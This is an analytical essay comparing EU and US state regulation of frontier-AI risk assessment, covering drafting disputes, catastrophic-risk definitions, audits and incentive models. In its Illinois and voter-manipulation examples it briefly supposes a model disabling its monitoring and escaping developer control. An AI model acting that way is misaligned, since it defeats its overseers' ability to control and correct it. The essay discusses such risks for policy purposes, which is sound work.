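Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the Parliament, wrote more bluntly on social media that "fundamental rights and democracy are not voluntary" and that developers should assess these risks without "a complex maze of additional narrowing criteria" (Dutch News, *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations*, 2025). The negotiators' statements are good evidence of what they intended, but the definition they agreed to includes the word "specific", which is itself a narrowing criterion.

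Civil society groups made similar complaints. A joint letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), objected that the drafters had downgraded fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to voluntary measures in an appendix. CAIDP, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had taken part in three of the working groups, wrote that the assessment of discrimination, privacy violations and threats to democracy had become "optional". Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* disputed the drafters' reasoning, arguing that such risks don't have to relate only to a model's high-impact capabilities, though the Act's definition makes that argument difficult.

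The critics were only partly right that these risks had become voluntary. Discrimination had lost its guaranteed place on the mandatory list, but images of sexual abuse had never been on it. They were an open question in the first draft, and in the second they were among the risks that developers were invited to consider.

The new wording was also stricter. The third draft required developers to select for assessment any other systemic risk that they could reasonably foresee and that was specific to their model's high-impact capabilities. The earlier wording had said only that they "may" do so and invited them to.

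Still, the critics' impression was understandable. The drafters had called the appendix a list for "potential consideration", and their accompanying note mentioned additional risks that developers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". Someone who read the appendix and the note, but not the measure itself, would have concluded that assessing the other risks was voluntary. The duty was also easy to avoid, because it applied only to risks that developers could reasonably foresee, and the drafters hadn't clearly required developers to look for them.

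### How much did lobbying matter?

Many critics suspected that pressure from industry and the US government had led to the changes. Fortune reported on 26 March 2025 that the leading American AI companies had recently increased their lobbying against parts of the AI Act, and that the lawmakers feared the Commission wanted to please the Trump administration. According to MediaLaws, US Vice President JD Vance had criticised EU legislation in February as too burdensome for American companies, and an unnamed expert working on the third draft expected growing pressure to "dilute or even eliminate" the Act.

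Developers also had direct access to the drafters. From the second draft onwards, the chairs and vice-chairs held workshops specifically for developers, on top of the working groups and written consultations. Other groups had access too. The consultation before the first draft drew 427 submissions, and the surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, thanked the chairs in its position paper *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025) for a workshop with civil society on 24 March, the day before the negotiators' letter became news.

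At least one change between drafts spared developers work on risks outside the mandatory list. The second draft required developers to define risk tiers for every risk they identified. In the third, the drafters required tiers only for the four mandatory risks and made tiers optional for other risks where they might not be appropriate, "as indicated in stakeholder feedback". The drafters didn't specify whose feedback, so their note doesn't show whether developers or academics asked for the change.

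The drafters cited no feedback for removing discrimination from the list, only their own two reasons. Developers would have had an obvious interest in a short list tied to frontier capabilities, but that doesn't show they caused the change, and not all companies welcomed the result. On 13 March, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a commentary from the company that runs the largest platform for sharing open models, objected that the drafters had enshrined "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk" and had reduced transparency requirements.

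The chairs responded to such suspicions mainly by describing themselves as independent experts whom the AI Office had selected partly because they had no financial interests in the outcome. This rules out the crudest form of influence, but an independent drafter can still give in to political pressure or worry that companies won't sign a Code they dislike.

The chairs' and vice-chairs' later behaviour is better evidence of what they believed. After finishing the Code, they still urged the Commission to enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. They no longer needed to get a draft accepted, so they probably believed in the specificity test. Pressure may have made them apply it more strictly in March than in December, and the timing is consistent with that. But the evidence shows only that companies lobbied and had access to the drafters, not that the companies' requests caused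 discrimination to be removed from the list.

### What each side got in the final text

Those who wanted a short mandatory list kept it, along with the specificity test and the optional risk tiers for any other risk.

The critics didn't get discrimination returned to the mandatory list, but developers must now search for other risks, rather than just give them "potential consideration". ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that this search includes risks to fundamental rights. A developer can no longer wait until a risk becomes foreseeable. The drafters also added public mental health and concentration of power to their examples, and put fundamental rights back into the definition of harmful manipulation.

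Some critics thought this wasn't enough. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a response from the human rights organisation WITNESS, concludes that the drafters put private-sector interests ahead of civil society's requests for stronger protection of fundamental rights.

The chairs call the whole Code "a voluntary tool" in the statement that artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. This describes the choice to sign the Code, so it doesn't establish whether assessing the remaining risks is voluntary under the final text.

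A developer that has signed breaks its commitment if it never looks at risks to fundamental rights. If it finds that the new model's capabilities make large-scale discrimination significantly more likely or more severe, it has to assess discrimination in full, even if the tests are expensive or the results might be embarrassing.

In between, however, the developer itself judges whether the harm is specific to high-impact capabilities, and it can still leave discrimination out if it decides the harm is not. Under the 2024 drafts, every signatory had to assess large-scale discrimination, whatever it thought of its own model.

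"Voluntary" is therefore the wrong word for the final text. The critics had identified a real loss on discrimination, where a developer's judgement replaced a fixed requirement. But signatories now have a stricter duty on privacy and the environment, which were never on the mandatory list, than in either 2024 draft.

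## How do US state laws divide the same choice?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires large developers to assess "catastrophic risks" from their frontier models. The legislators defined the term themselves, and a developer has no duty to assess a risk outside the definition, however serious it is. In the EU, by contrast, the four prescribed risks are a minimum, and a signatory of the Code has to search for others.

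The laws are so similar because New York and Illinois used the same basic template as California, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### California's definition

California's governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI laws, gives the full definition of catastrophic risk. There must be a "foreseeable and material risk" that what a developer does with a frontier model will contribute materially to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion "in damage to, or loss of, property arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

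- giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- engaging in "conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

Even then, a risk doesn't count if it comes from information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, or from lawful activity of the federal government. Harm that a model causes together with other software doesn't count if the model's contribution wasn't material. Property damage includes damage to intangible property but not a fall in the value of shares. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers added several of these exemptions by amendment and merged a separate definition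 of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk.

The definition excludes both earlier examples of unlisted risks. If thousands of copies of a trading model sell at once, most of the loss is in share values, and synchronised selling isn't one of the listed kinds of conduct. The harm from heavy chatbot use builds up separately in many people's lives, so it's hard to call it a single incident. An EU developer might also decide that these risks aren't systemic, but it would have to consider them first.

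SB 53 also covers fewer cyberattacks than the Code, which includes the help a model gives to human attackers. Suppose a criminal group uses a model to break into a hospital network, a member approves each step, and 60 patients die. The attack falls outside the cyberattack part of SB 53's definition because a human supervised it. It would probably have counted if the group had given the model a target and left it to work unsupervised. This is an odd result, because the legislators named AI-enabled hacking as a concern in the bill's opening findings and mentioned malicious use as well as malfunctions.

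### What SB 53 leaves to the developer

The duty to assess catastrophic risks applies only to a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Smaller developers of frontier models must publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses, but not a risk assessment.

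SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects, including safeguards, outside assessors and internal use of its models. The most important subject for the choice of risks is the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The developer sets these thresholds and chooses the tests, and the law doesn't specify how much risk is too much.

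It is also somewhat unclear whether a framework must cover every kind of conduct on the list. A developer might set thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks but ignore the possibility that a model could steal or extort money without supervision. The developer could argue that it only had to describe its approach and has done so. California's Attorney General could reply that SB 53 defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a framework that leaves out some of those risks doesn't comply.

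The Attorney General's reading seems better, but a signatory of the EU Code couldn't make this argument at all, because it has to analyse each prescribed risk. California's law covers loss of control more clearly than theft or extortion, because its section on internal use specifically mentions models that circumvent oversight.

A developer must follow the framework it publishes. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company with this duty. A developer may assess more risks than the law requires, but it has a small reason to leave them out of its framework, because the state could seek a penalty if it broke any commitment it added there.

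### New York's version

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of death or serious injury to "more than fifty people", or of more than one billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident. It also lists the same kinds of conduct and the same exclusions.

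The two laws require almost identical frameworks, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls them identical. New York's law differs in requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the ten subjects. This wording would help an official who wanted to object to a vague framework.

New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can make rules under the Act. The office may consider further reporting requirements, including making developers send it their frameworks. It might use this power to ask a developer why it set a threshold for one danger and not another. But the statute defines catastrophic risk, so the office can't add voter manipulation to the definition. It can recommend changes to the Act in the annual reports it must produce from 2028.

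Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must review every year the definitions in SB 53 that determine which models and companies the law covers. This required review doesn't include the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

### What can the Illinois auditor question?

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in early July 2026. The Act repeats California's definition, including its thresholds of "more than 50 people" and $1 billion, the kinds of conduct it covers and its exclusions. The requirements to publish a framework and undergo annual audits begin on 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that neither of the other states requires annual audits.

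Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor has access to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published.

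Under the Illinois Act, the auditor checks "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, which contains the rules on frameworks and published reports. Latham & Watkins' term, "compliance audit", is therefore more accurate than "safety audits of frontier AI models", the phrase in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). That phrase makes the audits sound like tests of the models.

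Those rules require developers to do more than follow their own frameworks. A developer's framework must cover the ten subjects, and the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It also can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

This lets the auditor question some omissions. Suppose a developer publicly claims that its model poses no risk of escaping human control, but the auditor finds internal test results in which the model repeatedly switched off its monitoring. The auditor could report the claim as misleading. If the framework had no threshold for loss of control, the auditor could also object that it failed to cover a risk the Act defines.

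But the Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the developer chose sensible thresholds or searched widely enough for dangers. The auditor's recommendations concern the developer's "policies and processes for ensuring compliance". An auditor who thought voter manipulation was the model's worst danger would find no requirement in the Act against which to check the framework.

Another provision suggests a slightly broader audit. Developers can comply with certain federal rules instead of the Illinois Act, but only if those rules require independent audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks" that are at least equivalent to the Illinois audits. The legislators therefore seem to have expected auditors under the Illinois Act to examine the assessment itself, not just whether the developer published one. However, because the provision refers only to catastrophic risks, the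 auditor can probably question the omission of a risk that meets the statutory definition, but not the omission of one that falls outside it.

### The state laws and the EU Code compared

| | EU Code | The three state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Who names the risks? | The drafters named four, and the developer adds others | The legislature; the developer may add others but doesn't have to |
| How severe must the harm be? | A "significant impact" on the Union market, with no number | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
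| Must the developer search beyond the list? | Yes, across five broad types of risk | No |
| Who sees the reasoning? | The AI Office, through the Model Report | The public sees the framework and summaries of assessments, with redactions; state agencies receive summaries of assessments of internal use; in Illinois, an auditor also sees internal documents from 2028 |

Developers still have to use judgement about harms near the numerical thresholds in the state laws, because nobody can forecast whether a model will contribute to 49 casualties or 51. The thresholds matter more for harms that people don't measure in casualties or property damage, such as a loss of privacy or an unfair election, because these can never reach the threshold on their own.

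The states also get less explanation of the developer's choice. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, argues that California will have to rely on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General" to enforce its law. This slightly understates what California has, because the state also receives incident reports and, normally every three months, summaries of the developer's assessments of internal use. But the developer doesn't have to explain in any of these documents why it set no threshold for a particular danger.

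Whistleblowers can fill only part of this gap. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a violation of the law or a serious danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who thinks the company has ignored a danger outside the definition of catastrophic risk would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### An example: manipulating voters

Suppose a political group uses a frontier model to chat privately with five million voters a week before a national election. The model works out each person's fears and uses them to convince many of the voters that their preferred candidate is secretly dying. Enough of them stay home to change the result.

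A developer that has signed the EU Code must assess this kind of risk before it releases the model. The group has used deception and personalised targeting to strategically distort the beliefs of a large population, which the Code calls harmful manipulation even though nobody was hurt and no property was damaged.

California's definition doesn't cover the scenario, because a changed election result is not a death, an injury or damage to property. The model also did none of the acts the statute lists. It didn't help make a weapon or escape anyone's control, and the group supervised it. Even if the group had let the model run the campaign alone, lying to voters wouldn't be murder, assault, extortion or theft. The closest crime is theft by false pretense, which the statute explicitly includes, but that means tricking people out of their property, and a vote isn't property.

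The scenario would have to change a lot before the definition might cover it. Suppose the model escapes its developer's control and runs the campaign by itself, and the disputed result leads to riots in which 60 people die. The scenario now includes conduct that the definition lists and enough deaths to meet its threshold. The developer could still argue that the riots weren't foreseeable, that the model didn't materially contribute to them, or that five million conversations aren't a "single incident". The developer would also be assessing the scenario as loss of control, since the definition wouldn't cover the same riots if a campaign team had caused them using a model that followed instructions.

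The outcome is the same in New York and Illinois because their definitions use the same wording. A company that has signed the Code and sells one model in both Europe and the United States must assess voter manipulation for the AI Office, but can leave it out of the framework it publishes under the state laws. Meta, which hasn't signed the Code, isn't bound in either place by a list that includes manipulation, though its general duty under Article 55 may still cover it.

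## Why give developers leeway at all?

California's legislators could close the gap in the voter example by adding manipulation to their definition, but the longer list would still contain only the dangers its writers thought of. The EU Code makes developers identify some of the dangers themselves. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gave this approach its name. The government orders firms to find and manage their own risks instead of prescribing the measures. Regulators of food plants and chemical works used the approach long before anyone applied it to AI.

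Regulators have simpler options, which are often better. They can prescribe equipment, such as a filter on every chimney, which works well when firms are similar and their technology changes slowly. They can also limit the result, such as the amount of soot a factory emits, and let each firm decide how to comply. This requires that inspectors can easily measure the result. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the case for making firms plan is strongest when neither option works, because the firms vary too much and the harm is hard to measure.

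Nobody can measure how much a new model has raised the chance of a pandemic, so frontier AI clearly meets the condition about measurement. It meets the condition about variety less well. The Code's drafters had in mind a small group of developers making broadly similar models, whereas food inspectors deal with thousands of different processing plants. But Coglianese and Lazer also count change over time as variety, and frontier models change quickly.

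### The case for discretion

Developers know things about their models that officials don't. They have seen the training data, the failed experiments and the unreleased versions, and they can repeat a worrying test the same day. Coglianese and Lazer assume that firms can usually find a cheaper way to reach a public goal than the government can. They also expect managers to follow rules more willingly when they have written those rules themselves.

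This argument is stronger for some risks than for others. A developer is well placed to test whether its model can break into a computer network, but it may know much less about how the model affects job applicants once another company has built it into a hiring tool. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that many harms emerge only after such integration, while developers often assess their models earlier. The Code requires developers to assess the risk of cyberattacks but leaves them to identify discrimination as a risk themselves, so they have more leeway on the risk they probably understand less well.

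New risks also appear faster than lawmakers can respond. OpenAI released ChatGPT more than a year and a half after the Commission proposed the AI Act, and Carey recounts that the negotiators then had to add rules for general-purpose models. In an older example he gives, the EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets to protect small fish, but experts later doubted the policy because removing the large fish left a poorer genetic stock.

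Models and their uses differ too. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) note that researchers at MIT have catalogued more than 1,000 risks associated with AI. Fixed rules rely on generalisations, which are hard to make about a technology with so many uses. Even under a ban on racial data, for example, a model can still learn to discriminate from postcodes, and the ban might prevent its developer from checking for this.

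Coglianese and Crum therefore want regulation to work like a leash, which someone must keep holding, rather than a guardrail, which protects people without anyone attending to it. Developers would keep watching for problems, and regulators or other outsiders would audit them.

Finally, a fixed list encourages developers to stop looking for other risks once they have checked the listed ones. Ziosi and colleagues cite Koessler and Schuett, who recommend lists of known risks to reduce blind spots but warn that a list can look misleadingly complete. Open-ended duties don't solve this problem, though. Coglianese and Crum warn that firms may "go through the motions" of risk management, and a developer can fill in a form headed "other risks considered" as mechanically as any other form.

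### Leeway over harms and leeway over causes

The classic examples of management-based regulation give firms narrower discretion than the Code does. To prevent chemical accidents, for example, the US Congress told the workplace safety agency to list dangerous chemicals. Firms that used more than a set amount of them then had to work out what could go wrong in their own plants, but they did not choose which danger to assess.

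Developers have the same kind of leeway when they write scenarios for the Code's four prescribed risks. For other risks, they also decide which harms to assess. Coglianese and Lazer take a regulation's purpose as given and ask only how to achieve it, so their theory gives less support to letting developers choose the harms.

Coglianese and Crum want firms to scan for harms that are hidden or hard to define, but they argue mostly against prescribing *measures*. A regulator could name thirty harms and let developers decide how to assess and prevent each one, so the difficulty of writing good technical rules for AI is no reason to keep the list of risks short. But the regulator might miss a harm, which justifies leaving the list open.

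### Developers gain by finding fewer risks

Coglianese and Lazer illustrate the most serious objection to discretion with a calculation. Suppose a firm is considering a study of its own operations that has a 10% chance of revealing an improvement worth $1 million to the firm, and will otherwise reveal nothing useful. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will do the study if it costs less than that.

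If there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal something that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will then force the firm to spend $2 million on it, this adds an expected loss of $200,000. The firm now expects to lose $100,000 overall even if the study is free, so it's better off not doing the study.

A developer faces a similar choice when it considers a doubtful risk, because assessing it may delay a release while rivals go ahead. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition already pushes AI companies to put capabilities before safety, and that secrecy makes their safety claims hard or impossible to check. Coglianese and Lazer add that the hazards only an insider would notice are often the ones a firm can most easily hide. Developers can therefore use the same knowledge that best justifies their discretion to conceal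 what they find.

Defenders of discretion can reply that the regulator should make the search compulsory. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm plans voluntarily if it expects the benefits to exceed the cost of planning, and it carries out the plan if the benefits of doing so still exceed the costs once it knows the results. They think neither condition will hold in most cases, so the regulator has to enforce both steps. An official can't easily see what a developer failed to find, but can check whom it hired to look, what they studied and how long they spent. The Code imposes a duty at each step, so it has the right structure if the AI Office enforces both.

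The threat of lawsuits might also give developers a reason to search for risks. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear security, based partly on work with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that a company can reduce its exposure to liability by keeping good records of how it manages risk. This is a weaker reply, because a record showing that a developer knew about a danger could also help the people suing it, and because the EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025.

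### Comparing lists and copying them

If each developer chooses which risks to assess, outsiders will struggle to compare the results. One company may report on mental health and another on concentration of power, leaving readers unable to tell which model is safer. Even when two companies assess the same risk, they may use different baselines. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. The researchers warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each model adds only a little risk over the last while the total keeps rising.

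A mandatory core list solves part of this problem, since every developer has to report on the same few risks. For other risks, the regulator can require developers to describe their search in a standard way while letting them reach different results. Differences between the lists are also useful to a regulator that sees all of them. If one developer lists a risk and four similar developers don't, the AI Office can ask the other four why they left it out.

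That advantage disappears if developers copy one another. A company that lists an unusual risk takes on extra work and may make its model look more dangerous than its rivals', while a company that uses the same short list as everyone else is unlikely to stand out. Judging from these incentives alone, it's plausible that developers will copy one another.

American negligence law offers a partial remedy. In a 1932 case that Kierans and colleagues describe, a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats didn't either, but its operator had still breached the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer couldn't excuse leaving out a risk just by showing that its competitors had left it out too. But a court would reach that conclusion only after the harm, so the AI Office would do better to apply the same standard when it reads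 a developer's list.

### Who decides what society should fear?

Unelected staff at AI companies help decide whether risks to mental health or democracy get as much attention as biological weapons. Carey accepts that regulators often delegate decisions about risk to industry, but finds it somewhat unusual to do so for risks this severe and wide-ranging. He also objects that developers helped draft the code that defines their own duties.

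When developers decide questions of fact, such as whether a model makes cyberattacks easier, they are only applying a definition of systemic risk that elected lawmakers wrote. This is less true of value judgements, such as how much damage to public debate counts as "significant". But a longer prescribed list wouldn't by itself make the choice of risks democratic, because the independent experts who drafted the Code weren't elected either.

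Developers could consult the people who might be harmed. Ziosi and colleagues report that many frameworks recommend this, but methods for doing it systematically remain limited or underused. Consultation would help a developer discover harms its staff hadn't considered. The objection would remain, though, because the developer would still choose whom to consult and what to do with the answers. It is better for a public body to decide disputed questions of value and give its reasons.

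### Rules and principles

Lawyers distinguish between rules, which specify what to do, and principles, which state an aim and leave the means open. "Test whether the model can solve these fifty hacking challenges" is a rule, while "Assess every systemic risk that could stem from the model" is a principle. A developer can obey the rule and miss a danger that the fifty challenges don't cover. It can also claim to have followed the principle after a cursory search, and officials will find that hard to disprove.

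Coglianese and Lazer show how much two regulations of the same general type can differ in specificity. Massachusetts requires firms that use toxic chemicals to make a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways to use less. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rules on chemical accidents list eight subjects that a firm's operating procedures must address, including initial startup and equipment inspections. An inspector can quickly see whether one of the eight is missing, but could argue with a firm for months about what counts as a reasonable effort.

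Vague wording also makes it easier for an inspector who has grown too close to a firm to resolve every doubt in the firm's favour. But very detailed wording removes the flexibility that made the approach attractive. Some regulators compromise by combining general binding duties with detailed, non-binding guidance.

The AI Office could publish guidance on risk identification saying, for example, that a reasonable search normally includes interviews with outside experts, a review of recent incidents and a written reason for each serious candidate risk that the developer rejects. A developer could search in another way if it explained why its method was as good. This would answer much of the objection that vague duties are unenforceable, without prescribing which risks a developer must find.

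### An illustrative calculation

A simple model with invented numbers can help compare the options. Suppose there are ten severe risks and a regulator's list names four of them. A developer finds any particular unlisted risk with probability *p*. If it finds the risk, it reports and assesses it with probability *q*. The probability that it finds, reports and assesses the risk is therefore *p* × *q*.

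If the law contains only the list, each developer assesses the four listed risks. If the law also requires a search, each developer assesses those four plus an average of 6*pq* of the other six. If there is no list and developers choose freely, each assesses an average of 10*pq* risks, assuming it treats all ten alike.

Let *p* be 0.7 and *q* be 0.5, so developers are fairly good at finding risks but report only half of what they find. The list alone then covers 4 risks, the list plus a search covers 6.1, and free choice covers 3.5. The table shows how these numbers change with *q* when *p* stays at 0.7.

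| Probability of reporting a risk once found (*q*) | List alone | List plus search | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 8.2 | 7.0 |

If a regulator raises *q* from 0.5 to 0.8, perhaps through audits or whistleblower protection, the combined design covers about 1.3 more risks. Making the search perfect while *q* stays at 0.5 would add only 0.9. With these numbers, getting developers to report what they already know helps more than improving their search methods.

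In the model, an unlisted risk is more likely to go unreported if developers copy each other. Each developer has a 35% chance of reporting the risk. If three developers search independently, there is a 73% chance that at least one reports it, and the AI Office can then alert the others. If two of them copy the third, the chance stays at 35%.

This model probably understates how well free choice works, because regulators tend to list famous dangers that developers might well assess anyway. If developers choosing freely had a 90% chance of assessing each of the four listed risks, they would on average assess 3.6 of them plus 2.1 of the other six. The total of 5.7 is close to the 6.1 for the combined design.

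The model's main weakness is the assumption that work on the listed risks doesn't affect the search for others. A safety team has limited time, and mandatory tests may use up much of it. Suppose developers are honest, with *q* at 0.9, but the tests reduce *p* from 0.7 to 0.3. The list and search together then cover 5.6 risks, compared with 6.3 under free choice in the original model. A list can therefore reduce the total, but only if developers would otherwise have searched well and reported honestly. If they report only half of what they find, free choice covers 3.5 risks, so the four on the list are an improvement even if the list ends the search altogether.

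The model also weights all risks equally and counts every listed risk as properly assessed. It therefore underestimates the value of a list that includes the worst four of the ten risks and overestimates the value of a list that developers treat as a formality.

### When does each design do best?

A list alone suits a field with a few well-understood dangers that change slowly. It may also be best when the regulator has too few staff to check developers' searches, since an unchecked search costs developers money and may find little that they are willing to report. A list alone may also be best if the rules come to cover hundreds of small developers that can't afford a serious search.

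Letting developers choose which risks to assess works best when regulators can't yet identify the main dangers but either have good reason to trust the developers or can observe them closely. It works poorly when a developer would lose a lot of money by reporting what it found.

The combination seems to suit frontier AI because officials can already name several severe risks, new ones are likely to appear, and developers have special knowledge and a motive to withhold some of it. Regulators in other fields often use similar combinations. US meat plants, for example, must identify their own hazards and also meet fixed limits on certain bacteria. Whether the combination does much better than a list alone depends on *p* and *q*, so a regulator that never examines the search loses most of the advantage.

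### When should a risk become mandatory?

Coglianese and Crum accept fixed rules where the path from a cause to a harm is clear enough. For instance, a regulation could require a chatbot to give crisis hotline details when someone asks how to harm themselves. Coglianese and Crum would still expect the developer to look for other problems.

Officials should need less evidence than this to add a risk to the prescribed list, because they don't have to know the right response. They need a credible path from the capabilities of frontier models to severe harm, and reason to think that most such models could contribute to it. They should also be able to tell a serious assessment from an empty one, even if no standard test exists yet. If only a few models pose the risk, the AI Office can raise it with their developers instead of making every developer assess it.

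Whether an assessment should be mandatory also depends on what developers already do. If nearly all of them assess a risk thoroughly, requiring them to do so changes little. The case for a requirement is much stronger if several of them leave the risk out without a good reason, especially if the harm would be irreversible and better evidence would come only after people had been hurt. Coglianese and Crum would impose stricter duties where an AI tool has already caused trouble. Incidents and near misses should count in favour of a mandatory assessment, but assessment of a danger such as an engineered pandemic should be mandatory before any incident occurs.

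Harm from heavy chatbot use might meet these conditions. Many frontier models power chatbots, and a good assessor could tell a careful study of heavy users from a few reassuring sentences. The case still lacks evidence that more capable models make the harm significantly worse. If two or three developers found this in their own data and others continued to omit the risk, the AI Office would have good grounds to seek to have it added to the list.

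For now, individual developers should probably decide whether to assess the risk in the trading example. Copies of a model can sell shares in unison only if many financial firms let it trade, and a developer whose model nobody uses in this way would learn little from simulating a crash. Assessing each mandatory risk also takes staff away from the open-ended search, so officials should be willing to remove a risk from the list if later evidence shows that frontier models add little to it.

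## What happened when other industries identified their own risks?

How much a developer's own search for risks adds to a fixed list depends on how honestly the developer searches and who checks the results. Other industries have worked under similar arrangements for years. The largest online platforms in the EU assess the risks of their own services, and banks assess risks that the standard capital rules leave out. Operators of oil platforms and military aircraft have had to argue in writing that their equipment is safe.

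| | Who names the risks? | Who checks? | What can the checker do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large online platforms in the EU | Lawmakers name four broad categories; the platform names specific risks within them | An auditor whom the platform pays, and the European Commission | The auditor can give a negative opinion; the Commission can fine up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Banks | International standards name three risks; the bank names all other material ones | The bank's supervisor | Demand more capital |
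| British offshore oil and gas | The operator | A government safety regulator | Refuse to accept the safety case, so the installation can't operate |
| The RAF's Nimrod aircraft | A defence ministry team and its contractor | An adviser whom the ministry hired | Withhold its endorsement |

### Online platforms under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess four categories of systemic risk every year: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections and public debate; and harm to minors and people's well-being.

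The DSA gives an open-ended list of systemic risks but doesn't define the term. Hacker and colleagues report criticism that this leaves its meaning to political pressure and negotiation with platforms. They still think the DSA captures systemic risk better than the AI Act, which ties the concept to the most advanced models.

The DSA's categories are harder to avoid. If a platform's advertising system shows well-paid jobs mainly to men, the platform can't reply that older systems did the same, because discrimination affects fundamental rights whatever the technology. But the platform could still write about fundamental rights at length without mentioning job advertisements.

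Platforms published their first risk assessments and audits in late 2024. A coalition of civil society groups reviewed them in early 2025 and found that the platforms had written a lot about what users post and much less about how their own recommender systems, which choose what each user sees, might spread it. The coalition also found few figures that would let a reader judge whether the platforms' safeguards worked.

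### The Temu case

The Commission has since fined Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, €200 million over an inadequate risk assessment. It opened proceedings in October 2024, reached a preliminary finding in July 2025 and imposed the fine on 28 May 2026.

Temu had listed illegal products as a risk but, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), had seriously underestimated how often customers would come across them. It had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. It had also not properly assessed how its recommender system, and the influencers who promote its products, could spread illegal goods.

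The Commission could show that Temu's estimate was wrong because a testing organisation had bought goods from the site on the Commission's behalf. A very high percentage of the phone chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had parts that could choke a child. The buyers had selected these products, so the results don't describe everything Temu sells, but customs and market surveillance authorities had also found high rates of illegal goods in the same categories.

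Consumer groups had done similar work. Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* that BEUC's May 2024 complaints helped trigger the investigation. BEUC later published tests of toys containing up to 240 times the legal limit of phthalates, chemicals linked to reproductive harm.

Temu called the fine disproportionate and objected that the decision concerned its first assessment, from 2024, and not its current systems. The second objection is weak because the Commission also relied on an interim assessment that Temu wrote in 2025.

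In August 2026 Temu submitted a plan to assess the risks of its own service, reliably measure whether its safeguards work, and study how its recommendations amplify illegal goods. ABC Color's *Bruselas acepta el plan de Temu para frenar la venta de productos* (2026) reported that a board of national regulators judged the plan only partly adequate and lacking in detail. The Commission still accepted it in October, with extra instructions. Temu then had four months to produce an interim assessment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). If Temu meets that deadline, the Commission will receive the assessment almost 28 months after opening the case.

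In a further preliminary finding announced on 17 November 2026, the Commission said Temu's safeguards were too weak. Temu had classed toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk, but The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) reports that the company didn't prioritise them for physical checks. A company can therefore identify a risk correctly and still do little about it.

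### Other platforms

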